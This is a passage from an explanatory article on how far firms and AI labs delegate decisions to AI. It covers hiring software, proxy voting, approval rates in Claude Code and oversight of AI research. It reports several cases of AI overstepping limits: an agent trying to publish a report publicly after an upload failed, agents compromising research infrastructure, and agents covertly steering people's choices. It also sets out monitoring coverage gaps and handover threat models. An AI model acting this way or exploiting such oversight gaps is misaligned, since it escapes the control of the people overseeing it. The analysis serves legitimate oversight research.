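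The case is still at an early stage. In May 2025, the court let it proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs (2026). Workday asked the court to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the resulting order of 6 March as "not much, carry on".

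In June, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's anti-discrimination law to proceed. Workday had argued that the law does not cover people outside California who apply for jobs outside the state, but she held that it could apply to what the company did at its California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). The court does not appear to have decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

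A hundred rejections are weak evidence by themselves. If each application had an independent 3% chance of success, about one in 20 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time, and at a 1% chance, more than one in three would be. To establish a disparate impact, the plaintiffs need the software's pass rates for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. Employers and Workday have the data to calculate these rates, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to obtain it.

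How much the software decides depends on how far down the list a recruiter reads. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the recruiter opens only the 50 highest-ranked applications. The recruiter chooses among those 50, which is the second step of delegation, but the ranking alone rejected the other 950. A flaw in one supplier's software might also lead many employers to reject the same person, whereas a biased recruiter affects decisions at only one company.

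Companies could have a person review AI rejections. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* summarises two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the organisation if a human manager then reviewed the decision. The studies measured how applicants felt about the review, and they might feel the same even if the review was very brief.

### JPMorgan's shareholder votes

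Asset managers vote on behalf of the people whose money they invest. Each year they help to elect companies' directors, approve executives' pay and decide on other shareholders' proposals. Many have relied on proxy advisers, which study each item and recommend how to vote. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, replaced the two largest advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ. Days earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to investigate proxy advisers, whose recommendations he considered political.

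JPMorgan's Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 shareholder meetings a year, gives recommendations to portfolio managers and manages the votes, according to *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform, "Proxy IQ"* (2026). A company memo described in ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* says that the platform will cover all aspects of voting at US companies, but its role appears to be smaller than full delegation. As long as the managers decide, this is the second step of delegation.

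JPMorgan could afford to have its portfolio managers consider each vote carefully. If each meeting had ten items, the firm would cast about 30,000 votes a year. Ten minutes for each would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time employees, a trivial cost for a firm of this size. But many meetings take place in the same few months of spring, and portfolio managers have other work. It would help to know how often they reject Proxy IQ's recommendations, and how often they used to reject those of ISS and Glass Lewis. A manager who always followed the old advisers had already delegated the vote, and following Proxy IQ instead only transfers it from those advisers to an AI system.

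### An AI on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign fund

In September 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds many of Kazakhstan's largest state companies, went further, at least formally, by appointing an AI system called SKAI to its board of directors with a vote. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It had taken part in six board meetings by the time of Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*. The prime minister, who chairs the board, led the first of these meetings, which reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

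Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, notes that the special law on the fund makes no exception for SKAI, the AI on its board. Directors also may not delegate their duties, yet people have to upload SKAI's documents, set up its part in meetings and sign its ballots when the board votes by post. Ospanov, who works at a law firm, advises investors to get written assurances in case someone challenges a decision SKAI took part in, which could include issuing shares or taking on large debts.

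According to Ospanov, the fund notified the stock exchange that it had elected SKAI as an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as an ordinary member, and the four independent directors among the board's eight members are all people.

The board has seven human members, so if everyone votes and a simple majority is enough, SKAI's vote could change a result only when they split four to three. The fund doesn't appear to have published how SKAI has voted, or whether it has ever disagreed with the chairman. SKAI's analysis probably matters more than its vote, because it may affect what the other directors think before they vote. The Abu Dhabi company International Holding has an AI called "Aiden Insight" that does similar work under the more modest title of observer, following board discussions and offering analysis.

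Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target for companies the fund owns to make up to 70% of their decisions "with AI support" within two years. That support could mean finding an old contract or writing the whole proposal, so the companies could meet the target without handing over much authority.

### What Anthropic's logs record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured some kinds of delegation directly, using records of millions of interactions with Claude, including those with Claude Code, an agent used mainly for programming. It measured how long Claude Code works before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. Half of these stretches last less than about 45 seconds. The cut-off for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

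Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong. This is a move from the second step of delegation to the third.

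The same study covered about a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 8% of 10-action tasks and 55% of 100-action tasks would include at least one irreversible action.

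Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made around 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The figures exclude sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. Those sessions presumably involve the most delegation.

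### People approved 97% of requests

The newest and most useful figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), because they include a test of how well people review requests. It reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which it secretly replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

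Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second AI checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Cases out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Only auto mode | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Adding the testers' approval to auto mode would have caught six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so routine human approval added almost nothing as a second check in this test. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so engineers protecting a real product may do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because the product it sells is more useful when it runs without stopping for approval.

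Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, and in October it announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. In auto mode, an action goes ahead unless software or a person stops it. This puts many ordinary users on the third step by default and also delegates much of the supervision to AI.

People were much more critical when Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of these rejections were probably matters of taste. But users know best whether a plan matches what they want, while reviewing a long series of technical commands mostly takes patience. A company that wants people to keep real control would do better to have them approve a few plans than hundreds of commands.

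### From programming to other decisions

Almost half of the actions in Anthropic's February study were software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can run tests and usually restore an earlier version if an agent breaks something, but an employer can't restore the job that a wrongly rejected applicant would have had. The study's measure of irreversibility obscures this difference. Changing an applicant's status to "rejected" in a database is technically reversible, so it might count among the 99.2% of actions not classed as irreversible, even though the applicant has lost the job.

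How much people delegate also depends on the product. Anthropic (2026) found that when people produced blog posts, the median conversation in its chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. If habits differ this much for the same task and supplier, figures from Claude Code are a poor guide to how a bank uses another company's model to review loans.

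Claude also made most of the classifications in these studies, including who took each decision and how risky an action was. Anthropic checked them against other data where it could, but it can't see what its customers do afterwards, so an agent may appear to act alone when a person reviews its work later that day.

### What firms report in surveys

Statistical offices survey the whole economy, but they mostly ask whether a firm uses AI, not what the AI is allowed to decide. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), based on a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. TechInformed reports that the share was just over 21% by the second quarter of 2026. In Britain, the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026, according to the ONS, the national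 statistics office.

Results vary widely between surveys. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census Bureau's 18% with 78% in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The higher figure weights firms by their number of employees, so large firms count for more. Weighting the Census data in the same way raises 18% to 32%, which accounts for less than a quarter of the gap. The rest must come from other differences, such as which firms are sampled, what they are asked and who answers.

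The *AI Adoption Research Report* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking of its outputs or decisions. Researchers interviewed 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, usually asking to speak to the person responsible for technology. The survey predates most of the agents in Anthropic's logs and could not detect staff who use AI without telling their employer.

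The 84% seems more reassuring than the logs, in which a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. Both figures can be right. The survey counts firms equally, so a shop where one person checks an AI-written advert counts as much as a company running thousands of agents, while the logs give most weight to the heaviest users. The survey also relies on managers' descriptions of how work is supposed to happen, whereas the logs record what people did.

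Neither source measures the quality of the checking. A developer who approves every request would count as a human in the loop in the logs, and the developer's firm could truthfully report "some checking" in the survey. Cigna, whose doctors signed refusals after an average of 1.2 seconds, could report the same. A better survey would ask what an agent may spend, sign, send or refuse without approval, and how often a person has reversed its decisions in the past month. No statistical office appears to publish such figures.

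### When Claude ran a shop

Anthropic has also tested giving an agent nearly full control of a very small business. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the products, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by message. People stocked the shop on its instructions.

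The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, after one employee's request for a cube led many others to ask for them. It passed up a $100 offer for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Staff also talked it into discounts. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, who got 25% off, Claude announced an end to the discounts but was offering them again within days.

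A second trial, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and gave Claude better tools for tracking costs and customers. Loss-making weeks became rare. Much of the improvement seems to have come from ordinary procedures, such as making Claude check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper, but the chief executive approved most requests for lenient treatment. Claude still nearly agreed to a contract for future deliveries of onions, which US law forbids, and offered someone work as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

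The Wall Street Journal tried a similar shop in its newsroom. Journalists persuaded the AI to give away its stock, including a games console, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Most customers don't try to make a shop fail, as the journalists did, but a business that handles money can expect some who will.

These trials used models several generations behind the best of late 2026, so their losses are a poor forecast of how current agents would do. The trials are still useful because they measured profit, which usage logs leave out. Claude's mistakes were easy to notice and cost little, since the owner was watching and the stock was mostly snacks. An agent that negotiates rents or dismisses staff could do far more damage before anyone noticed. According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, the company has since had Claude buy, sell and negotiate for employees in a marketplace at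 the same office.

### Europe's limits on automated decisions

The main European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018, before any of these agents existed. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Companies may still decide automatically if a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the decision.

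The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having someone approve whatever the software proposes. To prevent this, guidance from European data-protection authorities requires meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it, for example to refuse a loan.

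By this reasoning, an applicant whom an automated ranking placed at the bottom of a recruiter's list might have a claim in the EU, even though the recruiter formally made the choice. PSG's voice agent would probably be allowed because recruiters reviewed each completed interview, but the automatic threshold for online applicants looks more doubtful. Regulators would have to find out how heavily an employer relied on a score, which is as hard as it is with insurers' refusals.

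The EU's AI Act would make that easier. It classes software as high-risk if it filters job applications, evaluates candidates or helps decide on promotions and dismissals. Suppliers must test and document such systems and design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, European applicants will have to rely mainly on the older rule and on discrimination law.

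### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code is voluntary, so Microsoft can change it.

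In one of Anthropic's internal examples, Claude could not upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this, but under the rule about failing in Microsoft's draft, the model itself should have stopped and reported that the upload had failed. However, an agent that gives up at every obstacle isn't much use, and when auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue. Developers will have to train models to distinguish a safe alternative, such as another private folder, from a way around the rules, even when nobody has written down which folders are private.

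## AI companies handing research decisions to their own models

AI companies also use agents to develop their next models. A mistake in deciding how to train a model, whether it has passed its safety tests or when to release it can affect everyone who uses it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide the delegation of this research into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The figures they collected from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that AI does much of the work and nearly all of the safety monitoring, while people still make the biggest decisions.

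The handover would be complete if AI agents built their own successors without human involvement, an ability called recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company has not reached that point and does not consider it inevitable.

### Doing the work

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. An earlier figure, in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, was 80%. The share cannot rise much further, and it doesn't show who decided what the code should do. A researcher who describes an experiment in detail and has Claude program it has delegated the coding and some technical choices, but not the choice of experiment.

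In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. The ratio had been below 1 before June, and by November it was 5.7. A day of agent work is not necessarily worth a day of human work, since an agent can spend hours on something a researcher then discards.

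OpenAI's agents still fail often. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They did much better at checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI's September report.

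### What it means for Claude to "lead"

The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude "leads" seems to be the closest available measure of delegated decisions. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses a scale from 0 (AI plays no part) to 5 (AI is fully autonomous).

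| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI research work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5: full autonomy | AI works without people | None that Anthropic measured |
| 4: AI leads | AI completes most of a task from a general request; people supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
| 3: AI collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; people make the choices and put the parts together | More than 64% |
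| 0 to 2 | AI does less or nothing | Less than 10% |

When Claude "leads", people therefore still set the task and approve the result. This is usually the second of the four steps of delegation, or the third if people only intervene when something looks wrong. Along the way, Claude makes many small decisions that people may never learn about, such as which method to try first. The rise since February is still large, but a task can move from level 3 to level 4 just because a researcher stops putting the parts together by hand.

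A company's average could also stay at 26% even if AI led every task in several of its projects. The Next Web describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which Anthropic gave nine agents a problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. Anthropic wrote, apparently about the same project, that setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played".

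### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic uses AI monitors to check the records of its agents' sessions, called transcripts, for harmful or unwanted behaviour. The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those. Anthropic doesn't publish the total, but says that the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. This implies

lowest weekly total = 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million

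highest weekly total = 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million

People therefore read one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, and one in every 1 to 2 million overall. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors sent between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' transcripts for review.

Reading all 50 million transcripts a week is not feasible, because at ten minutes each it would take more than 200,000 people working full-time. Reading only the flagged ones would take about 420 people, which a large company could afford, but if most flags are false alarms, the reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless sessions.

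The figures describe safety monitoring on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Outside that monitoring, a researcher who asks an agent for an experiment normally sees the result, but may not check it carefully. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's admission that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". At Anthropic, people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. According to The Next Web, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. It is therefore a useful extra check, but a poor replacement for a careful engineer unless engineers were also missing most of those bugs.

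Anthropic uses AI to filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before people review fifty of them each week. Fifty could be enough, but that depends mostly on how well the filter selects them. If people chose the fifty at random from the flagged transcripts, a serious problem that the monitors had caught would have only a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person that week. The company says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or of the human review that follows.

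OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need at least 3,500 years to read the agents' output. Nobody had to read it, because a computer could verify the proof, but no such program can verify that a new model is safe to release.

### Who decides to train or release a model

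In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues write that the rise to 26% means companies are increasingly handing over "important high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment decisions". The figure doesn't support that claim, since people approve the work that Claude leads. The claim also conflicts with their later statements that companies have delegated decisions less than work or review, that people still set the overall direction, and that senior staff such as chief executives and chief scientists make the go/no-go decisions.

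OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because one sentence recommending a training method can determine what thousands of agents do for the next month.

The companies' actions are better evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier,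 Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure.

In all three cases, people stopped something the company had a commercial reason to continue. This suggests they can refuse in practice, whereas the reviewers at Cigna had the authority on paper and hardly used it. But three refusals don't show how carefully people examine the proposals they approve.

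People may also depend on AI for the evidence behind a decision. Agents now generate some of the data and simulated environments for testing new models, and they filter, summarise and analyse the results. A chief scientist reading such a summary is in a similar position to a commander reading an AI-ranked list of targets. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share who would have chosen it anyway, but it is a reason to doubt that a decision is independent of the AI just because a human makes it.

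Stopping one model also stops less research than it seems to. In August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model. The computing power used for that class of models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by shifting to other models. Anthropic's smaller-scale research likewise continues during its six-week delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

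### Why human steps become bottlenecks

Pistillo and colleagues expect people to lose these decisions too, because a process can only go as fast as its slowest steps allow. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and people need 20 of them to choose the question, check the work and approve the result. If AI does the other 80 hours of work ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 20 human hours would remain. In general,

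highest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the original time that human steps take

If 20% of the work is not sped up, the whole can become at most five times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967 for computers with several processors.

The temptation to remove people grows as the rest of the work gets faster. If AI took over half of the human work in the original 100-hour project and did it ten times faster, it would save 9 hours. Once the project takes only 28 hours, the same 9 hours are almost a third of the total.

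Anthropic has found that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. This may not support the argument, because one researcher can run several sessions at once, and an idle session doesn't necessarily delay a project.

The argument also applies much less to rare decisions than to daily ones. Suppose a company takes 180 days to develop a model, including five days in which senior staff decide whether to release it. Skipping their decision would save less than 3% of the time. If AI made the other 175 days of work ten times faster, the whole process would take 22.5 days, and skipping the decision would save 22%. A company under pressure will probably give up routine code review long before it gives up release decisions, but the pressure to give up release decisions will increase if research speeds up.

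### How much faster research has become

Faster staff do not make research equally faster, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times faster for overall progress to double. Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up required was much higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt:

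progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Five times as much labour with the same computing power would yield about 2.4 times the progress. This formula has no upper limit because it treats human and AI labour as interchangeable. The fivefold limit under Amdahl's law applies only as long as people still do some of the steps.

The best outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across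 different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

Tadepalli objects that AI's share falls below half after accounting for growth in the computing power used for experiments. METR had ruled out a different explanation, faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI with some of the growth in computing power for experiments. AI may have caused some of it indirectly, because a company has more reason to buy computing power for experiments if AI makes its researchers more productive.

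### Does the pressure act on every institution?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to economies, governments and culture. They argue that these systems serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions lose less by neglecting people, and those that insist on involving them may fall behind those that don't. People could lose most of their influence this way without any AI seizing power or anyone wanting it to happen.

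One objection is that competition is much weaker in most institutions than among AI companies, which fear that a rival's early lead could become permanent. Medicare can keep clinicians in charge of refusals without losing patients to a faster public insurer. But an office without a rival can still come under pressure when its caseload grows and its budget doesn't. Armed forces do have rivals, and in Gaza officers spent less time on each name when the army wanted more targets.

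Another objection is that people can control institutions that don't depend on their work. Shareholders rarely work for the companies they own, and Norway is still a democracy although oil pays for much of its government. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and some governments that depend on oil revenue are much less accountable to their citizens. These examples suggest that the outcome depends on how strong a country's institutions are before AI replaces much human work.

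Governments could also impose the same rule on all competitors. For example, if every AI company had to have a person approve each large training run, none would fall behind its domestic rivals by complying. This is probably the best answer to Kulveit and colleagues, but it requires enforcement and, for AI companies and armies, agreement between countries. Their argument also doesn't predict how fast decisions would pass to AI, so the figures from two AI companies can't confirm it for courts or hospitals.

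### When the handover might be complete

Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies expect full handover between 2027 and 2028. They cite OpenAI's September report and a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The OpenAI report doesn't predict full handover. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but one that works "under human supervision".

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that research could run into new bottlenecks. The speed-up used in the extrapolation could be anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, so the range of possible dates is very wide.

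There is also evidence that current agents lack an important skill, inventing new training techniques. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent one as good as a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing it, and their best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The test was hard, because it compared the agents with a human success, and most human attempts probably fail as well. These are early results for a single technique, so the next models could do much better.

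All these forecasts and tests concern what AI will be able to do. Full handover, as Pistillo and colleagues define it, also requires companies to give AI the authority to make every decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have both expressed reluctance. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Some researchers hope that automated research will help solve the alignment problem, but Fortune reports that many safety experts doubt it would keep up with AI's other capabilities. If they are right, a company that waits for proof of safety could wait well beyond 2028, unless competition leads it to go ahead without that proof.

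### What companies could disclose

AI companies choose what to publish about delegation, and each uses its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards centre to write common ones, with independent assessors or government staff checking the answers. Their main proposals are:

| Question | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| How much does review miss? | Share of deliberately planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor people find |
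| How quickly do people respond? | Time from an agent's action to a fix |
| How independently does AI work? | Automation level for each type of task, and any line of research in which AI leads every task |
| What may agents use without asking? | Computing power, training runs and tests that they can start themselves |
| Which decisions must people make? | A list of them, and any case in which an agent made one anyway |
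| Do people use their own judgement? | Share of planted bad proposals that they reject |

Planting flaws is an established way to test reviewers. US airport security adds images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the examiners already know. Anthropic did this when it hid dangerous commands among the requests that paid testers reviewed. But neither company has published such a test of the staff who read flagged transcripts. These tests may overstate how well reviewers normally perform, since people are more careful when they suspect a test.

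The method will be less precise for the biggest decisions because there are few of them. If senior staff caught eight out of ten planted bad proposals, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A company could collect more cases by giving the same staff old or invented proposals outside their normal meetings, but this would make the test less realistic.

Response time is easier to measure. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitors flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a sudden surge of flags would overwhelm reviewers, and calculate that 5,000 flags would take about two years to clear at 50 a week. This is too pessimistic, because reviewers in an emergency don't have to read every flag as long as they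 see the worst cases first. Anthropic already gets 100,000 flags a week and does not try to have people read them all.

The list of decisions reserved for people would be the easiest item for companies to publish, and it would reveal few technical secrets. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it did not specify which ones. If a company's list were public, outsiders could at least notice when the company removed a decision from it.

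Other proposals concern the research itself. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log how they use their computing power and publish the share that goes to each use, such as making models more capable or serving customers. That could reveal whether a pause had only moved work from one model to another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies set limits partly in terms of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

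Apollo Research has tested AI monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it stands to benefit from more outside testing. Its case for independent checks is still convincing, given the limits on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to keep it from competitors. The assessment was also supposed to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that part was dropped midway.
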